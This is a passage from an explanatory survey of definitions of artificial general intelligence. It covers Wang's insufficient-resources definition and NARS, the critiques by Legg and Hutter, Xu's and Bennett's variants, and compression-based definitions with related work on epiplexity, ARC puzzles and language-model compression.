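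- It is open. It has to accept any task or information that arrives in a form it can read, including tasks beyond its present skills and facts that contradict its beliefs.

A pocket calculator has limited memory, but enough for every sum it accepts, so its resources are limited but sufficient. Wang uses this distinction to criticize the economist Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, which describes how people make reasonable decisions with limited time and information. Wang argues that a system could trivially meet Simon's standard by accepting only the tasks it can manage.

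The assumption applies to a system's overall situation, so an intelligent system may still find some tasks easy. Wang argues that the shortage of knowledge and resources exists when the system starts a task, before it has found a way to do it, so completing the task does not show that the system had enough of both at the start.

Wang defines adaptation as a system's attempt to use its past experience to predict the future and allocate its resources. Unlike evolution, this happens within the lifetime of one system. The attempt may fail. Suppose a delivery robot has learned from fifty trips that the bridge is the quickest route, but one day it finds the bridge closed and arrives late. Its choice was still adaptive, because Wang judges the choice by the experience the robot had at the time.

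Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, argue that success at tasks should play a slightly larger role in Wang's definition. If the definition makes no reference to results, a system could revise its beliefs after every experience, never get better at anything, and still qualify as intelligent.

### What the definition excludes and admits

Under this definition, a program that solves a problem perfectly by a fixed method has no intelligence, however hard the problem is. Examples are a sorting program and the chess program that follows every line of play to its end. Wang describes the opposite of intelligence as "having a constant and invariant ability", which people call instinct in animals and computation in computers. A learner that starts with almost no skills and improves slowly qualifies as intelligent, even if a fixed program outperforms it for years.

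Wang says intelligence in this sense is useful in environments that change, but not too fast. In a stable environment, he says, a fixed program is usually simpler and more efficient, and in a completely unpredictable one neither approach works. He advises against using his own reasoning system for any application that already has an efficient specialised design.

The definition also explains the "AI effect", people's tendency to stop calling a problem an AI problem once a computer has solved it. Many researchers complain about this, but *Intelligence under restriction* calls it fair. Solving a problem for the first time takes intelligence, but afterwards a computer only needs to run the solution.

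A sympathetic commentary by Thórisson (2020), *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources*, explains that scarcity matters because even an hour's walk through a city involves too many interacting details for anyone to compute all the right responses beforehand and store them in a table. An agent in the physical world therefore has to create new programs as it goes, which ordinary software cannot do. Thórisson finds the word "adaptation" too loose, since even sand adapts to the shape of a bucket, and proposes "discretionarily constrained adaptation" instead. This means that the agent or someone else can add conditions at will, such as doing the dishes before noon or without breaking any.

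### How NARS divides its time

Wang designed NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, to satisfy his definition. Its grammar and rules of inference are mostly fixed, but it acquires most of its beliefs, goals and skills from experience and can revise them at any time. Each belief has a truth value that records how much the evidence so far supports it.

NARS usually works on many tasks at once. Some come from outside and others from its own reasoning, and it cannot follow all of them to their logical end. It divides its time according to priorities it estimates from experience. In a simplified example, three tasks have priorities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and NARS can take 100 reasoning steps before the next message arrives. The tasks get about 60, 30 and 10 steps. If the message contains an urgent task with a priority of 1, that task gets half of the next 100 steps, and the others get 30, 15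 and 5.

NARS also uses experience to select which beliefs to apply to a task, and it forgets some of what it has learned to save time and space. If someone asks the same question twice, the second answer may differ because the system's memory has changed.

NARS is a program, and Wang accepts that every computer ultimately follows algorithms. But he says that in NARS, unlike in a calculator, only the individual steps are fixed in advance, and the system combines them differently for each problem. He distinguishes his position from bounded optimality for the same reason. Bounded optimality selects the best program from a given set, whereas NARS has to assemble its solutions under unpredictable time pressure. But Russell and Subramanian's definition of bounded optimality ranks complete programs, including programs that learn, so it could also rank NARS.

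Wang requires a good definition to be simple, fruitful, close to common usage and sharp in the boundary it draws, but his own definition separates intelligence from computation less clearly than he would like. A chess program accepts any position in the format it can read, plays against a clock and cannot search to the end of the game. If it also learned from its games, it would seem to meet all the conditions, unless chess positions are too narrow a form of input. Wang allows limits on the form of a task but not on its content, and an input language that can express only chess positions limits both.

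### Do resources belong in a definition?

Legg and Hutter discuss Wang's definition alongside others that mention limited resources, and they call this condition "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that a definition does not need to mention limits on computation if those limits are an unavoidable part of reality. If the limits are avoidable, someone might discover a vastly more powerful kind of computer, and it would be odd to claim that the resulting machines were not intelligent.

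Legg and Hutter argue that people do not judge intelligence by the resources behind it. They imagine a rat that can learn and solve problems as well as a human, and say that nobody would think it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was much smaller. They would also accept a machine as intelligent if it used an absurdly large table of precomputed answers, provided that it performed well in a wide range of environments. They call getting the most intelligence per unit of compute a key goal of AI, but treat efficiency as separate from the definition of intelligence.

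Wang replies that every intelligence test he knows of has a time limit, whether or not the instructions mention it. He also says that people do not usually consider it intelligent to check every possibility and pick the best, which is basically what AIXI does. *Intelligence under restriction* adds that systems with limited and unlimited resources differ in kind, and that a limited system need not become more like an unlimited one as its resources grow. A theory that assumes away the limits therefore removes one of the defining features of intelligence. Wang thinks Legg and Hutter's definition describes a different problem from his own, though he does not call it wrong.

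Wang's resource condition distinguishes between existing machines, so the objection that it is superfluous fails. All real computers are finite, but most run software that accepts only tasks it can complete. His condition separates these from systems that have to deal with more than they can handle.

The rat example is a good objection to dividing ability by a resource budget. A rat's brain weighs about 2 grams and a human brain about 1,400, so if the two had equal ability, dividing by brain weight would make the rat 700 times as intelligent. This ratio is a reasonable measure of efficiency but a strange measure of intelligence. Goertzel's "efficient pragmatic general intelligence" has the same problem.

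Wang's definition does not divide performance by resources, so the rat would get no bonus for its smaller brain. The rat and the human would both satisfy his condition, because both have finite brains, face deadlines and meet situations they had not prepared for. A numerical cap is more vulnerable, since a limit of 100 grams of brain would admit the rat and exclude the human, which contradicts the same intuition. A cap avoids this only if it is high enough to admit every system being compared, or if there is an independent reason for it, such as the size of the computer that will run the program.

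The time limits that Wang mentions also support a condition rather than a divisor. Two candidates who give the same answers in an exam usually get the same mark, even if one leaves early. Legg and Hutter's formula sets no time limit, so an agent can compute for any length of time between an observation and its next action. The formula does penalise wasteful use of experience, because an agent that needs many trials to learn misses rewards in the meantime, and Legg and Hutter themselves say that a fast learner could be called "data efficient". Their objection to counting resources therefore applies to compute rather than experience.

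The example of the very powerful computer does not refute conditions like Wang's if the computer is still finite and open. If each extra half-move of lookahead multiplies a chess program's work by six, a computer a billion times faster can look only about eleven half-moves further, and a typical game lasts around 80 half-moves. More compute also cannot supply facts the machine has not yet observed. Such a machine would still have to choose what to ignore, so Wang could call it intelligent.

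AIXI is the harder case for Wang's definition. It starts without knowledge of its environment and adapts through experience, but it has unlimited computation. The definition requires both knowledge and resources to be insufficient, so AIXI does not count as intelligent, even though it learns better on average than any other agent. Legg and Hutter find this odd, and most people would too. No such machine can exist, however, so the definition gives an odd result about an idealized agent but does not misclassify a real system.

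Legg and Hutter raise a similar objection to a definition by W. D. Smith, which tests agents only on problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size). They say that if a breakthrough let some agents solve harder problems, those agents would surely be more intelligent. This is a good argument against limiting the tasks, since Smith's test would not measure the improvement. It does not apply to Wang's definition, which limits the system's knowledge and resources but not its tasks.

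### Xu: limited resources in an open environment

Bowen Xu, also at Temple University, looked for a version that most AGI researchers could accept. *What is Meant by AGI?* (Xu, 2024) defines an AGI system as a computer that adapts to an open environment with limited computational resources and satisfies certain principles. In an open environment, the future may contradict everything the system has learned, and the range of problems is not fixed in advance.

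Xu replaces "insufficient" with "limited" so that ordinary machine learning counts as intelligent, though not as generally intelligent. Under this definition, a neural network is intelligent during training, because it learns, but not afterwards if its developers stop the learning and only use the results. A brute-force search program is not intelligent. Xu considers the resulting definition of general intelligence almost equivalent to Wang's, because a system with limited resources in an open environment will run short of both knowledge and resources.

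Xu's version makes adaptation easier to test. While the environment is relatively stable, the system's performance must tend to improve by some metric, and its internal state must change in certain directions. A system that keeps revising its beliefs without performing any better would therefore fail.

Xu also answers a version of the "superfluous" objection, that anyone short of resources can buy more hardware. Xu accepts this for a single-purpose algorithm, because its developers can estimate its needs. A general system's needs have no such upper limit, so it eventually has to forget things, and a theory that assumes unlimited memory does not cover what to forget.

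Xu leaves the "certain principles" for other researchers to specify. Psychologists might require perception, planning and emotion, while those who care only about solving problems might require nothing. Xu moves Wang's real-time condition into this part of the definition because not all researchers consider it essential. This makes the definition easier to agree on, but two people who accept it can still disagree about every actual system if they choose different principles.

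### Bennett: an artificial scientist

Bennett (2025), in *What The F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, also starts from Wang's definition, but objects to treating intelligence as a property of software alone. Let $f_1$ be a program, $f_2$ the hardware that turns it into behaviour, and $f_3$ the environment, which determines whether the behaviour succeeds. The result is

$$f_3(f_2(f_1)),$$

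which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Changing the hardware or the environment can change the result while the program stays the same, so a claim about the program alone is incomplete. Leike and Hutter's finding that the choice of reference machine can make almost any policy look good or bad is an example of this problem. Bennett therefore assesses the whole system, including its body.

On this view, one system is more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can, and more. Bennett counts a system as AGI if it adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. Such an artificial scientist would have to set priorities, plan and carry out useful experiments, and learn what causes what. It would also have to balance gathering knowledge against acting on what it already knows.

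Resources matter because they affect which tasks a system can complete. Bennett includes both sample efficiency, or how few examples a system needs, and energy efficiency. Suppose two learners see the same three examples of someone fixing a table, and both can then fix tables perfectly. Bennett argues that, other things being equal, the more sample-efficient learner must also be able to fix something the other cannot, such as a chair. On this view, a measure of how many tasks a system can complete already reflects its sample efficiency, without dividing by the number of examples.

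Bennett's ordering gives a different answer to the rat example. It would rank a rat that could do everything a human can, on a rat's ration of food, above the human, but not 700 times above. The rat would complete all the human's tasks plus some that a human could not finish on so little food. Legg and Hutter would still reject this ranking, but it is less strange than the result of dividing by brain weight, because the rat can do something extra.

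### Degrees instead of a threshold

Wang's definition requires a system to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources, but it doesn't set a level of ability at which a system becomes AGI. The definition covers animals and already includes openness to new tasks, so a machine only as adaptable as a rat could count as a general intelligence. Gubrud's definition would exclude such a machine because it requires a machine to replace people in a factory or on a battlefield. Xu doesn't set a level of ability either.

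In *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, Wang (2022) proposes comparing systems by how fast they improve instead of setting a threshold. Let $S(t)$ be a system's skill at solving problems at time $t$, and $S'(t)$ the rate at which that skill changes.

- For a fixed program, $S'(t) = 0$.
- For typical machine learning, $S'(t)$ is positive during training and then falls to zero.
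- For a system like NARS, $S'(t)$ stays roughly constant, because it never stops learning.

Wang identifies intelligence with $S'$ and calls $S$ skill. Suppose system A scores 80 points every month, while system B starts at 20 and gains 5 points a month. B takes a year to catch up, but Wang would call it more intelligent from the start.

He argues that human IQ tests work in a similar way. People start life with roughly similar abilities, so a child who knows more than others of the same age has probably learned faster. Computers do not start out equal, and a computer's high score may come entirely from what its designers built in. Wang therefore recommends dynamic testing, which measures how much a system's score rises over time.

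The method assumes that a reasonable scale of skill already exists. On a 100-point test, a system at 98 has almost no room to improve, however well it learns, and a gain from 20 to 25 may be much easier than one from 90 to 95. The choice of test problems also introduces a bias, as Wang acknowledges, so each test provides some evidence but cannot settle the question.

If people want a number, Wang suggests scoring a system by the percentage of other tested systems it beats. A system that is more intelligent than 8 of 10 others gets an "IQ" of 80. If ten better systems then appear, its IQ falls to 40, although the system has not changed. Wang accepts that this score is only temporary. He also thinks that comparing systems is meaningless when their designers had very different ideas of intelligence, which rules out many of the comparisons people most want to make.

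When Wang compares versions of NARS, he considers one more intelligent if it has a richer language, more inference rules or more senses, and also if it uses time and memory more efficiently. Efficiency can be compared by running two versions on the same computer, without dividing performance by resources. The more efficient version will have better answers when time runs out.

Bennett does name a level, the human scientist, but a strict reading of the definition makes it almost impossible to reach. If a machine could complete a million tasks that no scientist can, but failed at one that a scientist completes, neither would be more adaptable than the other. Human scientists would fail the same test against one another, since a glaciologist and a pharmacologist can each do things the other cannot. To use the scientist as a practical threshold, someone would have to decide which scientist's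 tasks count and how many a machine may fail.

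## Compressing every pattern that the available compute can find

A definition of general intelligence can do without a human benchmark if it compares a system with the best that any procedure could achieve on the same resource budget. Compression allows such a comparison. Under the compression definition, a system is general, relative to a budget $B$, if its code length on any data comes close to the best that is achievable with the patterns discoverable within $B$. As an inequality:

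$$L_A(x) \le D_B(x) + \varepsilon\,|x| \quad \text{for all data } x.$$

$L_A(x)$ is the number of bits that system $A$ needs to encode the data $x$ within the budget. $D_B(x)$ is the smallest number of bits that any procedure can reach using patterns it can discover within the same budget, including the bits that describe the patterns. $|x|$ is the length of the data, and the tolerance $\varepsilon$ is the excess allowed over $D_B(x)$, as a fraction of that length. If a file has a million bits, the best discoverable code has 300,000, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the system passes if it needs at most 310,000 bits. On pure noise, it passes by storing the file unchanged, because no procedure could do better.

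This inequality combines several proposals and is not taken from any single one. The closest is *Artificial general intelligence through recursive data compression and grounded reasoning* (Franz, 2015), which proposes building a compressor that handles all data up to some level of complexity, and then raising that level. *Combinatorial Decision Dags* (Goertzel, 2020) bases general intelligence on recognising and forming patterns, and notes that the definition of a pattern can take running time into account. *Agentic System as Compressor* (Qin and Zhang, 2026) defines a quantity much like $D_B$ for AI agents: the shortest average code length that any agent built from a given model and set of tools can reach under a resource constraint.

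Qin and Zhang explain why the constraint has to cover both program length and compute. If program length is unlimited, a designer can write the structure of the data into the agent's program. If compute is unlimited and the agent has a checker for correct outputs, it can do without a message by trying every possible output until the checker accepts one.

The system may also need more compute than its competitors, because a specialist can use its whole compute budget on one kind of pattern while a general system has to look for many. AIXItl had the same problem, since it could take up to $2^l$ times as long as the agents it competed with. A workable version of the definition would allow the system a stated multiple of $B$, as asymptotic bounded optimality does with its faster machine.

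### Patterns that exist and patterns that a search can find

"Achievable within $B$" can mean two things. Under an existence standard, a short program for the data only has to run within the budget. Under a discovery standard, a procedure given only the data must also find that program within the budget.

Leonid Levin's Kt, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, also indicates how long a blind search for the program would take. Levin's search works in rounds. In round $k$ it runs every program of length $\ell$ for $2^{k-\ell}$ steps, so in round 10 a 3-bit program gets 128 steps and an 8-bit program gets 4. A program of length $\ell$ that needs $\tau$ steps finishes in round $\ell + \log_2 \tau$, which is the same sum that Kt uses. By then the search has taken roughly $2^{\ell + \log_2 \tau}$ steps.

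If the program has 20 bits and runs for 1,000 steps, the search takes about a billion steps, which a laptop can do in seconds. For a 100-bit program with the same running time, the search takes about $10^{33}$ steps, or tens of millions of years on a computer that performs $10^{18}$ steps a second.

The same search can solve any problem whose answers a computer can check. Achille and Soatto (2026), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, state the cost as

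$$T_U(x) \le 2^{\ell(A)}\, T_A(x),$$

where $T_A(x)$ is the time that the best specialised solver $A$ takes on problem $x$, $\ell(A)$ is the length of that solver in bits, and $T_U(x)$ is the time that the universal solver takes. The factor $2^{\ell(A)}$ is the same for every instance of a task, but it can be astronomically large.

Learning reduces this factor. Achille and Soatto prove that the logarithm of the greatest possible speed-up equals the information that the training data share with the solution. If experience shortens the description of a solution from 100 bits to 40, the search becomes $2^{60}$ (about a quintillion) times faster. Without a time limit, a system could solve every checkable problem by brute force, without learning anything. Achille and Soatto call such systems "savants" and propose measuring intelligence by success per unit of time or compute. Because prior learning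 can speed up the search so much, a claim about what a system can discover within $B$ should include what the system had already learned.

Universal search is a poor guide to how hard some patterns are to find. If a page of random letters is repeated a thousand times, any program that prints the result has to contain the page, which is thousands of bits long, so a blind search would never reach it in practice. An ordinary zip program detects the repetition in a single pass. Other patterns have short programs but are hard to recognise. Franz points out that the first few digits of π may not contain enough information to identify the rule behind them, which people found through trigonometry.

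Neural networks can also have simple solutions that training fails to find. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, 2026) presents a training objective that rewards transformers, the type of network behind most language models, for having a short description. On an algorithmic task, the objective favoured a simple solution that generalised well, but standard training methods failed to find it from a random starting point.

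### A million bits from a 256-bit seed

The two standards differ most for cryptographic generators, which expand a short random seed into a long string that looks random. The machine learning library JAX, for example, produces such a string by encrypting the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, using the seed as the key.

Suppose such a generator has 5,000 bits of code and turns a 256-bit seed into a million-bit file. The code and the seed together form a program of 5,256 bits, about half a per cent of the file's length, which runs in a fraction of a second. An observer who has the file and knows the generator but not the seed would have to search for the seed. There are about $10^{77}$ possible seeds, and trying half of them at $10^{18}$ a second would take around $10^{51}$ years. If the generator is secure, no feasible method is much better.

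Under the existence standard, every feasible system fails on this file, because $D_B$ is at most 5,256 bits and the system needs about a million, so general intelligence would require breaking ciphers. Under the discovery standard, $D_B$ is also about a million bits, and a system that stores the file unchanged passes. The discovery standard gives the more sensible result, and it resembles logical induction, which compares a reasoner only with strategies that run fast.

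The discovery standard has to fix the competing procedures before anyone draws the seed, and then compare their average code lengths over many draws. Otherwise, for any single file, some procedure has the right seed built in and "discovers" it immediately. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* by defining their measures for random sources instead of single strings. They prove that when a secure generator stretches $k$ random bits to $n$, the best code available to a polynomial-time observer still leaves almost $n$ unpredictable bits, even though the output's ordinary Shannon entropy, which ignores computing time, is only $k$.

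Good compression of such a source would also make it predictable. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) proves that if a method encodes samples block by block, at an average length close to each block's time-limited complexity, a learner can turn samples of the source into a fast program that predicts the next bit. The average length may exceed that complexity by a fixed multiple of $\log n$ bits per block, so longer blocks can reduce the excess to any chosen fraction of the data, which corresponds to $\varepsilon$. An efficient method that met the existence standard everywhere would therefore break every secure generator.

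All of this depends on unproven assumptions. Secure generators exist only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. A proof that one-way functions exist would also show that P does not equal NP, which is still an open problem.

Such assumptions can turn out to be false. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of three-part conditions, takes exponential time. In October 2026, an AI system at OpenAI refuted it with a computer-checked proof, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic published a separate refutation the same month, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). A faster algorithm for 3-SAT does not by itself break the generator in the example. Rewriting the search for a seed as a 3-SAT problem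 usually adds many thousands of variables for the generator's intermediate steps. An algorithm whose running time is subexponential in the total number of variables can still be slower than trying $2^{256}$ seeds.

The new algorithms do show a practical problem with the compression definition. $D_B$ refers to every possible procedure, including those that nobody has invented. Researchers can only compare a system with the methods they know, so a system that misses some patterns may appear to pass because the researchers have missed them too.

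### Epiplexity: separating structure from noise

A code length does not distinguish what an observer has learned from what remains unpredictable. Finzi and colleagues separate the two. They consider all probability models $P$ that can run within a time limit $T$, and pick the one that minimises

$$|P| + \mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P(X)],$$

the length of the model plus the average code length of data from the source $X$ under that model. The length of the winning model is the *epiplexity* of the source, and the remaining code length is its *time-bounded entropy*. Epiplexity measures structure and time-bounded entropy measures noise, both relative to the time limit.

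Suppose three models are available for a source that produces a million bits:

| Model | Length of model | Data given the model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats every bit as a coin toss | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 |
| Fast pattern model | 50,000 | 700,000 | 750,000 |
| Slow pattern model | 80,000 | 500,000 | 580,000 |

An observer without enough time to run the slow model would choose the fast one, so for that observer the epiplexity is 50,000 bits and the entropy is 700,000 bits. For an observer with enough time, the figures are 80,000 and 500,000, because the slow model captures structure in part of what had looked like noise.

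More compute never increases the total, but it can reduce the epiplexity. In Conway's Game of Life, simple rules turn cells on a grid on and off, and some groups of cells behave like moving objects. An observer with unlimited time needs only a short program that simulates the rules exactly. A limited observer may do better by learning the types of object and how they interact, which takes a longer description. Finzi and colleagues use this idea to explain how the game-playing program AlphaZero could learn so much from short rules and no human games, even though theories that ignore computing time imply that it learned almost nothing.

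Coin tosses have low epiplexity because they have no structure, and a simple alternating sequence has low epiplexity because its structure is so simple. Output from a secure pseudorandom generator also has very low epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues prove, assuming that one-way functions exist, that some sources have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length. Epiplexity therefore has no fixed ceiling, although this lower bound is far below the amount of structure that real datasets appear to contain.

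Researchers estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. The simpler method encodes each new piece of training data with the current network, then trains the network on it. A receiver can repeat the same steps, so the network's weights don't have to be sent. The total number of bits used above the final error level roughly measures what the network has absorbed. If the excess averages 0.5 bits per token over a billion tokens, the estimate is 500 million bits. A more rigorous method, which trains a student network on data from a teacher network, usually gives lower values but ranks datasets similarly.

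The formal definition only requires the best model to run within the time limit and does not guarantee that anyone can find it. The estimates are closer to the discovery standard because they use networks that training has produced. Epiplexity also describes data rather than the systems that learn from them. A definition of AGI can use it to show how much structure a system with a given budget could have learned from the data.

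### Testing compression on small programs and puzzles

Hernández-Orallo's C-test uses Kt to grade the difficulty of letter series. Kt suits this because each extra bit doubles the time a blind search needs, so a question with a Kt 10 bits higher takes about a thousand times as long. The language models that took the 2026 version did worse as Kt rose. The test covers only series short enough for someone to find the simplest rule.

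Franz proposes a test that covers all short programs. The tester runs every program up to a length of $L$ bits, stops each one after $t$ steps, and records the outputs together with the best program for each. The compressor then receives only the outputs. If the best program for a string $x$ is $p^o$ and the compressor finds a program $p$, its score is

$$r = \frac{|x| - |p|}{|x| - |p^o|}.$$

If the best program for a 1,000-bit string is 100 bits long, a compressor that finds a 280-bit program scores 720/900, or 0.8. The average score over all strings, $R(L)$, measures progress towards general compression. Once it is close to 1, the tester increases $L$.

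Franz's test avoids the problem of undiscovered patterns because the tester has already tried every program within the limits. $L$ has to stay small, since there are about 2.2 trillion programs of up to 40 bits and each additional bit doubles the number. Franz accepts this restriction and argues that AI should master all simple problems before moving on to complex ones, as people handle very diverse tasks but are bad at searching ten moves ahead in chess. The proposal included no results, and a compressor that does well on tiny programs might still miss the patterns in speech or photographs.

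*ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) presents CompressARC, a system that uses compression to solve the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. In each puzzle, a solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. CompressARC has only 76,000 parameters and learns only from the puzzle it is solving. It looks for a short program that prints the whole puzzle, including the missing answer. The program has to reproduce the known grids exactly but can put anything in the empty one. If the shortest program captures the rule, it will fill in the right answer.

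Searching all programs would take too long, so CompressARC considers only programs in which a neural network turns random input into a grid and extra bits correct its errors. Training adjusts the network and its input to reduce the number of bits needed for the input and the corrections. The rest of the program counts as a constant. Even finding the exact codes for those bits would take exponential time, so the system minimises an estimate of their length.

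CompressARC trained on each puzzle for 2,000 steps, which took about 20 minutes. With two guesses per puzzle, it solved 20 per cent of the public evaluation puzzles and 34.75 per cent of the training puzzles. A standard image network, also trained on one puzzle at a time, solved 0.75 per cent of the evaluation set. Systems based on large language models had scored up to 87.5 per cent, but they had learned from vast amounts of data.

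The result shows that compression can produce solutions to unfamiliar puzzles with very little data, but not that compression alone was responsible. Liao and Gu designed the network so that rotating a grid or swapping its colours changes the output in the same way, and they used the training puzzles to improve this design. The standard image network was not adapted to the puzzles in this way. CompressARC therefore has considerable knowledge about grids built into its design, even though it has no pretraining.

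### Code length as a function of the search budget

Qin and Zhang apply code length to whole AI systems, including the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and feedback. For each task, they measure how much information the system still needs to produce an acceptable result.

In their main test of search budgets, the system compressed 64 children's stories of 55 to 160 words each. It wrote a summary, and a small language model then tried to recreate the story from it. The code consisted of the summary, 3 bits to select one of eight random seeds for the recreation, and 1 bit to indicate the method. Another model judged whether the characters, conflict, main events and ending had survived. If no recreation passed, the system encoded the original text exactly, which took 445.5 bits on average. Qin and Zhang varied how many summaries the system could try before it chose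 the one with the shortest code:

| Summaries tried | Bits per story | Stories recreated from a summary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 292.1 | 64.1% |
| 8 | 175.3 | 100% |
| 16 | 154.1 | 100% |
| 32 | 137.8 | 100% |
| 64 | 127.5 | 100% |

Much of the gain from trying up to eight summaries came from finding one that worked. Beyond eight, the extra search only found shorter ones. Increasing the budget eightfold cut the code length from 175.3 to 127.5 bits, or 27 per cent, and each doubling saved less than the one before. A single figure for how well this system compresses stories would therefore mean little without the search budget. The experiment was small and relied on a model's judgement of meaning, so the results are weak evidence about other systems.

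Code length can also reveal progress that success rates do not. Two systems that succeed with probabilities of $2^{-100}$ and $2^{-10}$ might both fail all hundred trials of a test, but their code lengths differ by 90 bits. Qin and Zhang use such differences to measure what each part of a harness contributes. Giving a language model relevant documents reduced the code length of the answer to a question from 24.46 bits to 6.17, while irrelevant documents shortened it by only 2.95 bits.

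### Pretraining as approximate universal compression

Developers pretrain language models to predict text, which is the same as training them to compress it. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* that this can approximate universal compression if the data are varied enough.

Their argument starts from the fact that training data come from many sources, so a model has to infer the kind of source from the text so far. Suppose half the training sequences come from a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time and half from a coin that lands heads 10 per cent of the time. After two heads, the probability that the first coin is in use is about 99 per cent, so the best forecast for another head is about 89 per cent. A network that minimises its average error has to make this forecast even though its weights no longer change,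 which means it has learned to apply Bayes' rule, as AIXI does.

If the ideal forecaster gives the true source an initial weight of $w$, its expected total code length is at most $\log_2(1/w)$ bits longer than if it had known the source in advance, however long the data. For a weight of 1/1,024, the limit is 10 bits.

If the training sources included every computable one, with more weight on those that have shorter programs, the ideal network would match Solomonoff induction, Ray Solomonoff's uncomputable prediction method, which AIXI uses to model the world. With real training data, the network's knowledge is limited to the sources and patterns that the data represent. The argument also assumes that the network is large enough to represent the ideal forecaster and that training finds it, but Shaw's experiment showed that training may fail to do so.

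There is some evidence that the approximation works. Networks have matched exact Bayesian forecasts on fairly complex artificial sources, and Chinchilla, which was trained mainly on text, compressed images and sound better than specialised formats. But Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues also cite tests in which advanced language models systematically violated a condition that Bayesian forecasts must satisfy. The researchers attribute these violations to the gap between the ideal and finite networks.

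*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) objects that good compression is only weak evidence for such an approximation. Any general predictor has to exploit common statistical patterns, but a system can do this without considering the programs that might have generated the data. A program that uses only letter frequencies can compress English, but it cannot find the rule behind the digits of π. A stronger test would use data that look statistically random but follow a short rule that is feasible to find.

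The case is weaker still if the model's size is added to the size of the compressed data. Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) note in *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* that large pretrained models then compress worse than standard software, and that simply removing parameters makes their predictions worse. They trained small networks on 165 gigabytes of text, images or sound to find model sizes at which this total was competitive.

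### Compression is not action

A system can predict well and still be unable to act. Someone who has only watched a barometer and the weather can predict a storm when the needle falls, and can compress a record of both, but cannot tell from that record whether pushing the needle down would cause a storm. Li (2026) argues more generally in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* that learning to reconstruct observations cannot identify what they mean to an agent. To learn what they mean, the agent has to learn how its actions change the world.

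Defenders of the compression definition can reply that the data may include actions and their results, and that a system has to predict what its actions will do in order to compress such data well. Genewein and colleagues report in *From AGI to ASI* that a good enough predictor could in principle do most of what AIXI does. They still think a general agent would need planning and decision-making as well as prediction, and it is unclear how much of this training by reward already provides. The compression definition therefore covers one part of what an agent needs, and a system could meet it without being able to run Gubrud's factory.

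### Most of the bits may be noise

Finzi and colleagues find that the structure in a typical dataset takes up far fewer bits than the noise. An important pattern may therefore hardly affect the code length. In one of Qin and Zhang's experiments, telling a small language model which chess moves were legal saved 3.28 bits per move, or about 260 bits over a game of 80 half-moves. A one-gigabyte video of the game has 8 billion bits, most of which describe details such as lighting and image grain. Even with a tolerance of one part in a million, a system could use 8,000 more bits than necessary and still pass, without knowing the rules of chess.

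Li argues that an agent with limited memory and energy has to throw most of this detail away. The same image almost never occurs twice, so the agent can learn from experience only by treating many different images as the same situation. A test that requires it to reproduce every pixel rewards keeping the detail instead.

Qin and Zhang's story test avoids this problem by requiring only that certain features survive, so the result depends on which features are chosen. When they required the judge to check more of the plot, the code length rose towards that of exact reproduction. Epiplexity also avoids the problem by leaving out the noise, but Finzi and colleagues point out that it does not measure whether the remaining structure is useful for a particular task.

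### The choice of data

The definition refers to all data, but a test can only use a sample. Most possible files are incompressible, so choosing files uniformly at random would give almost every system the same score. Testers therefore have to choose sources with patterns, which makes the test depend on a task distribution, something the definition seemed to avoid.

A simple change to a text can make it much harder for a model to compress. Qin and Zhang reversed the characters in each line of a sample from Wikipedia. A small language model needed 2.877 bits per byte to encode the reversed text, but only 0.742 when it could use a tool to undo the reversal. The two versions contain the same information, and the rule that connects them can be stated in a few words. Whether the model counts as a good compressor of this text depends on its having the tool, or enough time and ability to discover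 the reversal itself.

Qin and Zhang accept that every compression result depends on the data, the standard of accuracy, the model, its tools and the budget. They regard this as a strength, because people always use AI systems under particular conditions. But this dependence also means a practical compression test supports claims only about the sources it samples and others like them.

### Bennett's alternative to short descriptions

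In *Computable Artificial General Intelligence*, Bennett (2022) rejects compression as a proxy for intelligence because the shortest description of something depends on the language it is written in. Leike and Hutter showed how badly this can affect AIXI. Bennett proposes choosing the "weakest" set of rules that explains the examples, meaning the one that applies to the most tasks. For example, the rules of chess are weaker than a record of one game because they apply to every game.

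Suppose a machine accepts the numbers 2, 4 and 8 but rejects 3 and 5. The rules "powers of two" and "even numbers" both fit. Which rule is shorter depends on the words available, but "even numbers" covers more cases in any language, so it is the weaker rule. Bennett proves, within a formal model that treats an agent as part of its environment, that choosing the weakest rules maximises the ability to generalise, and that choosing the shortest is not necessary for this. Weakness was also a better guide to generalisation than description length in Bennett's experiments. A computer can calculate weakness if the model has a finite vocabulary, although the calculation may take a very long time.

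The better guess can depend on how the examples arose. If someone chose 2, 4 and 8 without knowing the rule and the machine accepted them, "even numbers" and "powers of two" explain the result equally well. If the machine drew the three numbers at random from those it accepts, "powers of two" is a much better explanation. There are 50 even numbers up to 100 and seven powers of two, so encoding the three draws takes 16.9 bits under "even numbers" and 8.4 under "powers of two". Counting how many tasks a rule covers also assumes a particular task distribution, in which every task has the same weight.

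Bennett's objection applies most strongly to choosing between models by their length. It applies less to scoring predictions of new data by code length, because a system that chose its rules for their weakness would also encode the data more briefly if those rules predicted better.

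## Logical induction: a reasoner that no fast strategy can beat

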